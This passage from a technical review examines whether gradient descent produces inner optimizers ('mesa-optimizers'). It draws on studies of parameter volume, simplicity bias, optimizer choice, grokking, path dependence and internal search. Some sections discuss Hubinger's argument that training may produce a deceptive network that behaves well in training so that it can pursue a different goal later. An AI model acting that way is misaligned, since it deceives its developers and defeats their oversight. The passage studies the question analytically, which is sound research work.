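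Mingard and colleagues couldn't sample random networks directly, because almost none would fit 10,000 images, so they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly when the layers are infinitely wide. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.7 per cent of the results of gradient descent and 99.96 per cent of the random samples. A few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the results for each method, and the frequencies of the most common functions usually differed by less than a factor of ten between the two. They found broadly similar agreement with other optimizers, other architectures and other data, including film reviews.

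The agreement was much weaker when they randomized 20 per cent of the training labels. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3 per cent of the random samples, but only 24.3 per cent of the trained networks. Training found nearly all the high-volume functions and also many low-volume ones. Mingard and colleagues suggest that gradient descent favours high-volume functions only when the differences in volume are large enough to outweigh everything else that affects training.

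In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) sampled real networks by a method they call guess and check. They drew every parameter at random between −1 and 1, and repeated this until the network classified all the training examples correctly. This is feasible only with very little data, because a coin-flipping classifier would get 16 labels right about once in 65,000 tries and 32 labels about once in four billion. They used LeNet, a small image network, with more than 10,000 parameters, and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. A network of this size can classify the training images perfectly and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. But the networks they found by guessing did about as well on the test images as networks trained by gradient descent with a similar loss.

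The restriction to a similar loss matters because guess and check mostly finds networks that only just fit the data. In a presentation of the work, Chiang acknowledged that gradient descent would do much better without the restriction.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem. Starting parameters between −1 and 1 are unusually large for this network. They produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the classifications are right, and gradient descent almost stops before it has improved the network much. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With that starting range, gradient descent was about as accurate as guess and check. With a standard, smaller range, gradient descent made far fewer errors. Guess and check was unaffected, because rescaling a layer of this network doesn't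 change its classifications.

| Task | Test error, gradient training | Test error, random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Even or odd digits, 10,000 images (Mingard and colleagues) | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Radar signals from the ionosphere, 301 examples (Mingard and colleagues) | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Even or odd digits, 20% of labels randomized (Mingard and colleagues) | 13.4% | 5.8% |
| 0 or 7, 16 images, large starting parameters (Peleg and Hein) | 16.4% | 17.2% |
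| 0 or 7, 16 images, standard start (Peleg and Hein) | 3.7% | about 17% |

The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Mingard and colleagues found a closer match as they increased the training set from 1,000 images to 20,000. With only 16 images, many more functions fit the data, and the optimizer can have more influence on which one training finds. But Peleg and Hein also found that widening the networks improved results under gradient descent and not under guess and check, so the optimizer must have some effect that volume doesn't explain. Deepening the networks harmed both methods about equally, which they attribute to the architecture.

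*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies the question mathematically in a simpler setting, reconstructing a table of numbers from fewer measurements than it has entries. This is possible if the table has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few patterns. For instance, if the rows are multiples of each other and the first row is 1, 2, a row that starts with 2 must continue with 4. The learner represents the table as a product of several matrices, which act as the layers of a network.

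Alexander and colleagues proved that as the layers get wider, guess and check gets worse, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the training data. In the simplest case, with two matrices, each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms. As the number of terms grows, the entries behave more like independent random numbers, so the known entries provide less and less information about the missing ones. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent does well on such problems, so in this case it has a useful bias that volume lacks. But Alexander and colleagues also proved that in deeper networks with suitably normalized parameters, guess and check improves, eventually becoming perfect. Their width result covers networks with no activation function or a symmetric one such as tanh, but not ReLU networks. Madhow and Wang's bound does cover ReLU networks, but it also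 gets weaker as the network gets wider, so the two results are compatible.

### Where the bias comes from

If random networks that fit the data tend to generalize, something about the architecture must make random networks simple. *Neural Redshift* (2024) supports this with a variation on Chiang's experiment. The result held under a different loss function, but disappeared when an "unbiased learner" architecture replaced the usual one. So random sampling favours some functions over others, even though it is neutral between parameter settings.

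Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this bias in small networks. The networks had ten layers of 40 units, took seven bits as input and gave a yes or no answer. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. To estimate a function's complexity, K, the researchers wrote its 128 answers as a string and measured how well the string compressed. They then drew 100 million random networks.

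The probability of a function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its complexity in bits. This is close to the weighting that the Solomonoff prior gives to programs. A function that was ten bits simpler than another was about a thousand times as likely, but there are also about a thousand times as many functions at the higher complexity. These effects cancel, so a random network was about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity.

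To show that the bias matters, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range in networks with tanh units. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this advantage no longer offset the greater number of complex functions. After training on half of the 128 inputs, these networks did much worse than the original networks on the other half when the target function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. Similar changes also hurt networks that classified handwritten digits and photographs.

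This is the best evidence for premise 3 in roughly its original form, because compressibility is a stand-in for description length. But K measures the complexity of the list of answers, while premise 3 is about the algorithm that produces them. A network that searches and a network that uses fixed rules have the same K if they give the same answers.

### Predicting without describing the mechanism

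If gradient descent ended at each behaviour exactly as often as random sampling would, one could predict the result by listing the behaviours that fit the data and comparing their volumes, without knowing anything about gradients. Premise 1 would then be useful for prediction even though training never compares two networks, as it already is for the one-parameter network.

The evidence supports a limited version of this. The volumes that Mingard and colleagues estimated in 2020 varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and for common functions they matched the training results to within about one order of magnitude. Volume should therefore predict the result of training well when one behaviour has vastly more of it than the others. If two behaviours differ in volume by only a factor of ten, the details of training could easily determine which one is learned. Mingard and colleagues similarly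 distinguish why large networks generalize at all, which they think volume mostly explains, from why some generalize better than others.

Nobody knows which side of this line mesa-optimization falls on. The experiments counted two networks as the same if they gave the same answers on a set of at most 100 images, so they provide no information about internal search. In principle, the volume argument also applies to mechanisms. If two mechanisms give identical answers, most of the networks with those answers will contain whichever one leaves more of the parameters free. But the experiments didn't test whether gradient descent favours mechanisms that take up more volume in parameter space.

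The experiments also started every run from random parameters. Developers often train a model further after its first phase, starting from a network that already has a lot of structure. A forecast based on the whole of parameter space may poorly predict what happens near one point in it.

### A different optimizer, a different solution

Volume depends on the architecture, the data and the range of parameters, but not on the optimizer. So if two optimizers fit the same data with the same architecture and find different kinds of solution, volume alone can't explain the difference.

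Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) report such a case in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. Muon is a fast optimizer that developers have used to train large language models, including DeepSeek-V4. The gradient for a table of parameters contains several independent patterns of change, some stronger than others. Ordinary gradient descent moves furthest along the strongest patterns, whereas Muon makes them all about equally strong before it takes a step.

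In a two-layer network without activation functions, gradient descent starting from small weights learns the patterns in the data one at a time, strongest first. The time it needs for each is proportional to 1/s, where s is the pattern's strength. A simplified version of Muon learns all the patterns at the same speed, but stronger patterns have more to learn, so the time for each is proportional to √s. If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent learns the stronger one in a quarter of the time it needs for the weaker one, while simplified Muon takes twice as long for the stronger one. Gradient descent therefore passes through a series of increasingly complex solutions that simplified Muon skips.

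The consequences were clearest in a task with seven input sources and seven output channels, all connected through one shared layer. Each source had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to turn each number into a fixed pattern of outputs. It was trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel. With ordinary gradient descent, the network also gave the right answers for the other 35. With simplified Muon, it fitted the 14 combinations perfectly but failed on the rest.

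Gradient descent had found a solution of approximately rank 4 for a shared 64-by-64 layer. A table of that size and rank takes about 500 numbers to write down instead of 4,096. Gradient descent therefore did favour a solution with a shorter description here, as premise 3 predicts, but another optimizer with the same score did not. Dragutinović and colleagues report a similar failure to extend to related data in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained with the full version of Muon.

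A preference for strong patterns isn't always an advantage. In another experiment, each image of a digit also contained a bright pixel whose position revealed the digit. The network trained with gradient descent relied more on the digit's shape, while the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, it became the stronger pattern, and the Muon network then did better than the gradient descent network on images without it. Predicting what training will favour therefore requires specifying the optimizer and the data as well as the architecture. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) similarly argues that the emerging theory of deep learning is a mechanics of the training process.

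### Deep learning as program synthesis

According to Furman, deep learning searches for simple programs, a process he calls "program synthesis". Besides the network that learned modular addition, he cites InceptionV1, an image classifier in which researchers traced how later units combine earlier ones. A unit that responds to dogs' heads gets its input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and the same edge detectors help to recognise wheels, faces and buildings. Reusing parts this way makes a program shorter.

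Furman also points out that a network can memorize images with random labels, but the same network generalizes when trained on the real labels. His explanation is that a short program fits the real labels, while only something like a lookup table fits the random ones. This result is consistent with his hypothesis, but also with the other kinds of simplicity, because fitting random labels also requires a function that is sensitive to small changes in its input and occupies very little of parameter space.

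The modular addition example has the same problem. Furman notes that weight decay drove the network from memorizing to the trigonometric method. There, the solution with the smaller norm was also the more compact algorithm, but the pair (3, 1) shows that this isn't always so.

Furman's defence of the name brings his view closer to the local-adjustment reading. He wrote in the comments that he expects deep learning "is doing something closer to constructing programs than enumerating over them", and that gradient descent builds something incrementally. A reader who had worked in a program synthesis laboratory found this confusing, because listing programs one by one is a standard method of program synthesis. The reader later agreed that networks are biased towards simple solutions made of parts, but expected them to find "a simple-ish solution but not the simplest". Premise 4 of the argument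 about mesa-optimizers is about the shortest description. If training usually stops at a moderately compact algorithm, it doesn't follow that training finds an optimizer, even if the shortest algorithm is one.

Another commenter doubted that a general preference for simplicity could be enough to explain how well networks generalize, because architecture and data preparation also affect it. Furman himself identifies a deeper difficulty. Programs are discrete, but a network's parameters can change smoothly from a setting that contains some subroutine to one that doesn't, with no obvious point at which the subroutine disappears. Until someone defines which program a network implements, claims about that program's length remain imprecise.

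### Singular learning theory

Furman hopes that singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models with redundant parameters, will help. A comment under beren's *thoughts on loss landscapes and why deep learning works* explains that much of the theory concerns how the volume of good parameter settings shrinks as one demands a lower loss. Apart from a possible logarithmic factor, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum follows the rule

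V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the learning coefficient. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly.

In the one-parameter network, the loss is 4(w − 3)². It stays below ε when w is within √ε/2 of 3, a range of width √ε, so λ is ½. If 20 parameters each matter this way, λ is 10, and if 50 do, λ is 25. Making the required loss a hundred times smaller then shrinks the volume by a factor of 10²⁰ with 20 parameters and 10⁵⁰ with 50. This repeats the volume argument without assuming that each parameter has exactly 8 bits. The theory also covers parameters that matter only in combination. The network a × b × x has two parameters, but near any solution one can raise a and lower b to compensate, so λ is still ½.

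The learning coefficient can therefore measure how much of a network is in effective use, even when its parameter file won't compress. But it is closer to the size of a circuit than to the length of a program, because a step repeated with separate parameters adds to it each time. The classical theory is also about Bayesian learning, which weights every parameter setting by how well it fits the data, and Furman acknowledges that gradient descent may behave differently.

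He suggests that gradient descent also favours settings with redundant parameters, because the gradient is small in directions that don't affect the output, which makes those settings hard to leave. This mechanism is different and needn't give the same result. For instance, gradient descent never leaves the point where a and b are both zero, but a Bayesian learner with enough data would give that setting almost no weight. The effect also matters only if training reaches such settings.

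Furman's example of the difference is a pseudorandom function, a short program whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know its key. The parameters of a large enough network could encode such a program, and an ideal Bayesian learner would find it fairly quickly from examples. Gradient descent can't find it in any reasonable time, even though the program is short and fits the data perfectly, because a training run that did so would break the cryptography that makes the outputs look random.

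## What small steps can reach, and in what order

The pseudorandom function is an extreme example of a short algorithm that fits the data perfectly but that gradient descent can't find. The five premises don't account for this possibility, but the 2019 paper discusses it. Hubinger and colleagues note that almost every training method in use is a form of local search, and they think this will probably continue. They define reachability as how difficult it is for the base optimizer to find a particular learned algorithm. Local search can produce a mesa-optimizer only if performance improves at roughly every step along some path to it. If every algorithm near a very good one scores badly, training may never reach the good one.

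Optimizers may be especially hard to reach in small steps, because much of an optimization algorithm might have to exist before any of it improves performance. A planner has to generate options, predict their results, rate those results and act on the best option. If nothing connects the ratings to the action, the other parts don't affect the output.

The paper makes another local argument, about the order in which components develop. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter to improve the score given the current values of all the others, so it may not develop a component until the components it depends on work well enough. Components with few dependencies should therefore develop first, so the paper argues that proxies may form before more accurate objectives. Unlike premises 3 and 4, which compare finished algorithms, these passages are about how training would reach them.

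### An optimizer with a start-up cost

The toy model from the 2019 paper can show how much the route matters. A start-up cost of 400 bits caused only a small dip. Suppose the cost is 2,000 bits instead, with the same budget of 10,000, so that an inner optimizer contributing x bits costs 2,000 + x² to build. This number is only an illustration, since nobody has measured such a cost in a real network. With 100 instances, the total for each instance is

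(10,000 − 2,000 − x²)/100 + x = 80 + x − x²/100

for any x above zero, and 100 if there is no inner optimizer.

| Strength of the inner optimizer (x) | Total bits per instance |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 10 | 89 |
| 20 | 96 |
| 27.6 | 100 |
| 50 | 105 |

A process that can compare every value of x will choose 50, but one that starts at zero and accepts only small improvements will stay at zero, because having an inner optimizer weaker than about 27.6 bits scores worse than having none.

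### Ways past the barrier

The example assumes that the first 2,000 bits achieve nothing until the whole optimizer works, but some parts of a planner may be useful on their own. A way to evaluate chess positions can help a player that never looks ahead, and looking one move ahead is usually better than not looking ahead at all. Suppose that 1,200 of the 2,000 bits go into parts that are as useful as any other tuning, so training would build them anyway. Only the other 800 bits then achieve nothing until the whole optimizer works. The dip shrinks from 20 bits to 8, and the inner optimizer becomes worthwhile at about 8.8 bits. If every part were useful as soon as it appeared, there would be no barrier.

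Gradient descent changes all the parameters at once, but it computes each slope with the other parameters held fixed, so it can fail to build parts that are only useful together. In the network a × b × x, when a and b are both zero, changing either one alone leaves the output at zero, so both slopes are zero and neither parameter moves. Real networks start from small random values, so a part is rarely missing entirely, and the other parts give it at least a weak signal.

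That signal gets weaker as more parts have to work together. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a chain of weights that all start at 0.1, and we train it to turn 2 into 6 with a learning rate of 0.01. The slope for each weight is proportional to the product of the others. Two weights reach 1 in about a dozen steps, five take about 1,400, and ten take about 50 million. All three chains can improve at every step, but the chain of ten may improve too slowly to matter.

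The loss also barely changes during most of this progress. In the five-weight chain, the weights take about 1,200 steps to grow from 0.1 to 0.2, while the loss falls by less than 0.01 from its starting value of 36. The remaining growth takes fewer than 200 steps. Real networks have many chains and often have shortcuts between layers, so these numbers aren't forecasts for them, but the example shows how a mechanism can develop for a long time before performance jumps.

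Many parameters may also open up routes around barriers. With one parameter, the loss (w² − 1)² has low points at −1 and 1, with a hump between them. With a second parameter, the loss (w² + v² − 1)² is zero everywhere on a circle that joins those two points, so a network could move from one to the other without a rise in loss. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a companion post to Hubinger's talk on deceptive alignment, suggests that low-loss paths may be abundant between solutions that look very different. But gradient descent won't necessarily follow such a path. In this example, the slope is zero everywhere on the circle, so gradient descent stops wherever it reaches the circle unless noise or something like weight decay moves it on.

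### Grokking

A network trained on addition modulo 113 first memorized its training examples and only later learned to add numbers it hadn't seen. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. It shows that training doesn't always get stuck at a solution that already works, like memorization.

Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, proposes that gradient descent favors general circuits, where a circuit is a part of the network that does a particular job. In Pope's example, a network can memorize two answers with two separate circuits or with one combined circuit. Training strengthens the combined circuit whenever either example comes up. Only one example strengthens each separate circuit, and training on all the others tends to degrade it. Pope suggests that circuits repeatedly merge in this way until one computes the actual rule. "General" here means only that a circuit handles many training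 examples. Even the combined circuit just memorizes its two answers.

If Pope is right, training might favour a planner that helps with every task, whether or not it has a short description. But the planner would first have to work well enough to contribute to the answers, so we would still need to explain how small training steps could reach it.

Pope found some support in the loss curves from a replication of the grokking experiments. The loss on unseen examples began to fall at around step 13,000, but the lowest values of the training loss didn't begin to fall until around step 23,000. This suggests that a more general method was developing before it improved the training score. Rohin Shah proposed instead that the network memorizes the data, moves around mostly at random and eventually finds the true rule, which is simple enough for the network to become confident quickly. He acknowledged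 that his explanation didn't predict the early fall in the loss on unseen examples.

Shah suggested that if he was right, a much higher learning rate would speed up grokking once it had started. Another commenter, Tom Lieberum, tried this on modular addition, and a tenfold increase cut the generalizing stage from about 1,700 steps to 150. But in Pope's test, a tenfold increase stopped the network from converging, while a fiftyfold increase made it converge sooner. On a harder task with permutations, no increase helped. Shah concluded that one can't simply raise the learning rate tenfold when grokking starts. Pope didn't think faster convergence would have favoured either explanation, so the experiments did little to show which was right.

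The comment *One important step in replacing shallow circuits with general circuits* objects to Pope's hypothesis on the grounds that the narrow circuits still contribute to correct answers, so removing them reduces accuracy. It compares this to a metal whose grains never merge into a single crystal because the energy barrier is too high. One answer is that a network could run both methods and gradually shift from the narrow circuits to the general one, since if both give the right answers, so does any weighted average of them. Weight decay could drive the shift if the general method needs smaller parameters to produce the same output. But this requires both methods to exist already, so it doesn't explain how training builds the general one.

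*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* predicts nearly the opposite of what Pope does. Once a network has a reasonably good strategy, refining it is usually easier than replacing it, even if the replacement would be simpler. Training would then tend to end with combinations of shallow circuits. Shah thought Pope's gradual merging probably describes most networks, but not grokking. He expected grokking mainly in simple mathematical tasks where the only options are memorization and the true rule. If he is right, we can learn little from grokking about whether a language model would progress from heuristics to search. In *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose a mechanism for language models that resembles Pope's, in which shared gradients lead to shared solutions that generalize. They report that it can explain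 how circuits emerge.

### What path dependence implies for learned optimizers

Hubinger cites grokking as evidence of low path dependence, because the network arrives at the exact rule regardless of what it did earlier. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he asks whether an advanced network would pursue what its developers want, or only behave well in training so that it could pursue another goal later. If path dependence is low, he compares the finished networks by how hard they are to specify and how much computation they need, and if it is high, he compares the routes training could take to reach them. His best guess is that training would produce a deceptive network in either case, but he needs a separate argument for each.

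According to the companion post, if path dependence is high, developers can learn a lot about the final network by inspecting it halfway through training, and early corrections are likely to last. But two laboratories that follow almost the same procedure could get very different networks. If path dependence is low, their networks should be similar, but a late reorganization could invalidate earlier findings and undo earlier corrections.

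The post also separates several questions that "path dependence" can cover, including how much random runs differ and how much an early intervention changes the result, which can have different answers. One commenter expected basically no path dependence in most current networks. Another described a small network that trained for about 100 steps with a penalty on the size of its parameters, and then without it. For at least 5,000 more steps, the network kept a way of dividing up the data that it wouldn't have learned without the early penalty. The second commenter argued that even if only one random start in 10¹⁵ leads to some result, a simple intervention might bring it about. The first agreed that this was probably possible but wouldn't call it path dependence, so their disagreement was mainly about the term.

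### Runs that differ only by chance

Many experiments on this question repeat the same training with a different random seed, which sets things like the starting parameters and the order of the data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, the BERT study that Hubinger cites, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier varied. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, every model scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

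McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentences in which word overlap is misleading. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although both contain the same words. The models' accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. They were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in the test, so chance had a large effect on some behaviours and little on most. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work which found that models using syntax and models relying on overlap were in separate low-loss regions.

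Ordinary test scores can also exaggerate differences between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning BERT 1,000 times on another task. The standard deviation on the test set was 0.80 percentage points, but the estimate for unlimited test examples was only 0.21. The same estimate for a larger version of BERT was 2.08. None of these standard deviations is large enough to account for a range of 66 points.

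In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. Two rules fit the training examples equally well. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary, as English requires. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the second gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" No training question came from a sentence like this, where the two rules give different results.

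Qin and colleagues trained 50 models on each of several data sets, and all of them scored 100 per cent on questions like those in training. On sentences that distinguish the rules, some models' scores kept fluctuating, but every model whose score stabilised got either 100 or 0 per cent. The data determined how much chance affected the outcome. Most of the data sets included statements for the model to copy as well as questions. All 50 models failed to learn the English rule when none of these statements had a clause embedded in the middle, but they strongly favoured it when every statement had one. Results varied most when the data mixed both kinds of statement or had an intermediate variety of sentence structures.

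In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found similar splits in arithmetic. They trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks with one layer always failed. Some runs began to succeed at three layers, but it took larger networks for most runs to succeed. This is fairly direct evidence that reachability matters, because when some runs succeed and others with the same architecture fail, the failed networks could have implemented a working algorithm but training didn't reach it.

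Larger networks were more consistent from run to run in one experiment but not in another. Zhao and colleagues replaced the top attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model, with random values, then trained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the 80 runs of the half-billion-parameter version split into two groups. One scored near zero because it hadn't learned to give valid answers, and the other scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. All 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter version did about as well as guessing or better. But in the question-forming task, three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent, while most six-layer models scored 100 per cent and some scored 0. The six-layer models applied a rule more consistently, but chance still affected which rule.

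Other recent results are more mixed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning procedure with different seeds and found a spread in scores about twice the benchmark's sampling error of 3.4 percentage points. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracked language models' predictions during training. The predictions became similar, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again, faster in larger models and not at all in the smaller ones. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found much the same large-scale internal structure in four small models with different seeds, although one feature developed differently.

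*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds across 3,264 combinations of grammatical feature and language design, and found that most results barely depended on the seed. But three runs can easily miss an uncommon outcome. If one run in ten learns a different rule, three runs will all agree about 73 per cent of the time.

Differences between seeds don't by themselves refute the search reading, because randomly drawn networks that fit the data would also differ from one another. If the English rule had four times the parameter volume of the other rule, about 80 per cent of draws would follow it. Volume could then predict how often each result occurs, but not the result of any single run. It would be stronger evidence against the search reading if the order of events in training changed those frequencies.

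### Changing the history on purpose

*The Order Is The Message* (2026) reports an experiment on modular arithmetic that changed only the order of the training examples, which covered 0.3 per cent of the possible inputs. With a structured order, the network generalized to 99.5 per cent of cases. With a random order and the same amount of computation, it reached 0.30 per cent. The structured order also eliminated grokking's delay before generalization, which the paper attributes to random ordering in this task. This weakens Hubinger's use of grokking as evidence that the route training takes doesn't matter, although random order is the usual practice and the experiment covers only one kind of task. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers still have no standard way to measure how much training history matters.

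Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested whether later training erases the effects of task order. Pairs of image networks started with identical weights, learned the same tasks in opposite orders and then trained on the same data. Their performance became similar, but their internal activity still differed measurably after 50,000 further updates. If such lasting differences extended to the algorithm itself, one network could be a mesa-optimizer while another that performed equally well was not. But simple classifiers trained on the internal activity recovered practically the same information about the images from both networks, so these networks may have differed only in how they encoded it.

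## Is an internal search worth its cost in a network of fixed size?

Premise 4 is that the shortest description of a complex policy is an optimizer plus an objective. Even if that is true, and training favours short descriptions and can reach this one, the network still has to run the optimizer with the fixed amount of computation it has for each pass from input to output. Vendrov based his 2022 case against the compression argument on this limit.

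### A fixed budget for every answer

Vendrov thinks people expect training to find short programs because human programmers write them. A programmer's time usually costs far more than a computer's, so a short program that tries many possibilities is often the best choice. Training a network, by contrast, looks for the parameters that give the best approximate answers within fixed limits. In Vendrov's rough picture, the network has at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiply-adds in each step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results.

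A search can quickly use up a fixed-size network's computation and memory. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, two by each player, leads to 30⁴ = 810,000 positions. Vendrov's network could do about 6,000 multiply-adds for each position and would have about one bit of memory for each. Chess programs save work by skipping lines that can't affect the choice of move, and in the best case they need to evaluate only about 1,800 positions. But they use earlier results to decide what to skip, so they need more sequential steps, which the network also lacks.

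In a network of fixed size, computation used for search is unavailable for improving a direct policy, which gets from the position to a move without comparing options. This tradeoff differs from a time penalty on programs, which favors those that finish early. An ordinary network does the same amount of arithmetic whatever it computes, so it gains nothing by being quick, but a search displaces other computation the network could have done. The search would have to make up for that loss through its short description, and Vendrov doubts that gradient descent favors short descriptions enough, if at all.

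A network with spare capacity can run an internal search without displacing much else, but it is also under little pressure to be compact. In most networks, parameters and computation run out together, because each forward pass uses each parameter in only one layer. So a network that would benefit more from the compactness of search also tends to have less computation to spare for it.

*Searching for Search*, a 2022 post from the AI company Conjecture, adds a reason to doubt that a search would even be compact inside a transformer. Each layer has its own parameters, so a transformer that uses an evaluation routine at ten successive layers within one pass has to learn ten copies of it. It can reuse parameters in parallel, because each layer treats every position in the input the same way. This counts against premise 4 itself, since an optimizer that is short in a programming language may be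 long when encoded in a transformer's parameters.

### Where a search might still pay

Vendrov allows for several exceptions, such as randomly generated mazes. These have few regularities for a direct policy to exploit, so searching is at little disadvantage to the alternatives, and even a weak bias towards simplicity could make training favour search. But the limit on serial steps still applies. A network that explores outwards from the start by one cell per step can cover only 50 cells of a path in 50 steps.

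Future training methods might also create a bottleneck like the genome's, for example if developers spread training over many machines with little bandwidth between them.

Control is another exception, because the argument is only about search. Gradient descent might still produce controllers, including hierarchies of them. A thermostat compares the current temperature with a desired one and acts on the difference. A learned controller could likewise represent outcomes and behave as if it had a goal without considering any alternatives.

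A commenter suggested that networks might learn many heuristics and a small, efficient search that uses them. Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree. He wouldn't call a network that ran five steps of gradient descent internally and then acted very search-like, because whatever set up the starting point and the error signal would have done most of the optimizing.

### What counts as search

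Wentworth replied with his broader notion of general-purpose search, which covers anything that takes a goal from a broad class and returns a plan. His examples include A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, A\* finds routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, and uses a heuristic to decide which to extend, rather than listing complete routes and comparing them.

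The heuristic can also come from a general method, such as ignoring some of the problem's constraints and solving the easier problem that remains. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the best route is a straight line, so straight-line distance to the exit is a useful guide to which way to explore. On an open grid of 100 by 100 cells, a search that always moves closer to the goal can get from one corner to the opposite one by visiting about 200 cells, while a search that explores evenly visits nearly all 10,000. Wentworth also argues that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone who is short of time should look for a gap in the calendar first, whether they are planning a holiday or a trip to the shops. A network could therefore learn one set of heuristics and reuse it for many goals.

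Vendrov used "search" to mean evaluating many candidates and returning the best, which Demski calls selection. He considered A\* a central example, but not human planning, since people may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities and rely on abstractions and analogies for the rest. He objected that Wentworth's definition would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves simultaneous equations by direct calculation. Oliver Sourbut objected similarly and wanted to reserve "search" for processes that propose options and weigh them. Wentworth replied to Vendrov that he meant methods that work on a broad range of problems.

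| Process | Evaluates many candidates (Vendrov) | Takes in many kinds of goal and returns a plan (Wentworth) |
|---|---|---|
| A\* route-finding | Yes | Yes |
| A person planning a shopping trip | Hardly | Yes |
| Gauss–Jordan elimination | No | Disputed |
| A thermostat | No | No |

Much of the dispute between Wentworth and Vendrov is therefore about the meaning of "search". Neither expects a network to list 810,000 positions, and Vendrov accepted that general methods for producing heuristics are a strong reason to expect something like A\* inside trained networks. They still disagree about Wentworth's claim that reusing one planner for every part of a problem makes a network more compact. Vendrov replied that this favours search only in recurrent networks, because they can run the same parameters repeatedly and the transformers of the time could not.

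The two meanings also matter to different parts of the argument about mesa-optimizers. The 2019 definition requires a search through a space of options, which is close to Vendrov's meaning, and his cost argument is strongest against that definition. The danger in premise 5 comes from a system that can find effective ways to reach the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations. Wentworth's meaning is more relevant to that danger, because a system could do this without enumerating options.

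### Direct and amortised optimization

Beren Millidge draws the distinction differently in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer works out the best response to each situation as it arises, as a chess program does when it looks ahead. An amortised optimizer has already learned a mapping from situations to good responses, and applies it. Collecting the solutions and learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, but each use afterwards takes little, so the initial computation is spread over many uses.

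In the 2019 toy model, the bits that go into tuning heuristics are amortised optimization, and the x bits that the inner optimizer contributes in each instance are direct optimization.

With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best solution to the problem, but an amortised one only gets better at predicting the solutions in its training data. A direct chess program needs little more than the rules and a lot of computing time, while an amortised one must learn from a very large number of games. Millidge therefore expects amortised systems to stay closer to their past behaviour, and direct ones to be able to depart much further from it.

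Many systems combine search with heuristics, as AlphaZero does with its hand-written tree search and learned heuristics. People also seem to combine them, acting mostly from habit but planning when a task is new and important.

In these terms, the question about mesa-optimizers is whether training an amortised system will create a direct optimizer inside it. Millidge thinks it might, since solving a problem is sometimes the best way to predict its solution. But he thinks architecture is the main constraint, because a forward pass of fixed length, without recurrence or support for branching, makes a powerful internal search hard to build. He reaches nearly the same conclusion as Vendrov without assuming anything about whether training prefers short descriptions.

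### Chess without a hand-written search

Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a plain network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing this. Its data came from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, searching for 50 milliseconds per estimate. The 15.3 billion estimates took about 8,864 days of computing time.

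The largest model was a transformer with 16 layers and 270 million parameters. It learned to predict Stockfish's evaluation of a possible move in a given position. To choose a move, a simple hand-written program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction. The program therefore compares about 30 options but does not look ahead.

In fast games on Lichess, the model reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it can't have relied on memorized positions. They also ran a tournament between programs, whose ratings aren't comparable with the Lichess rating against humans:

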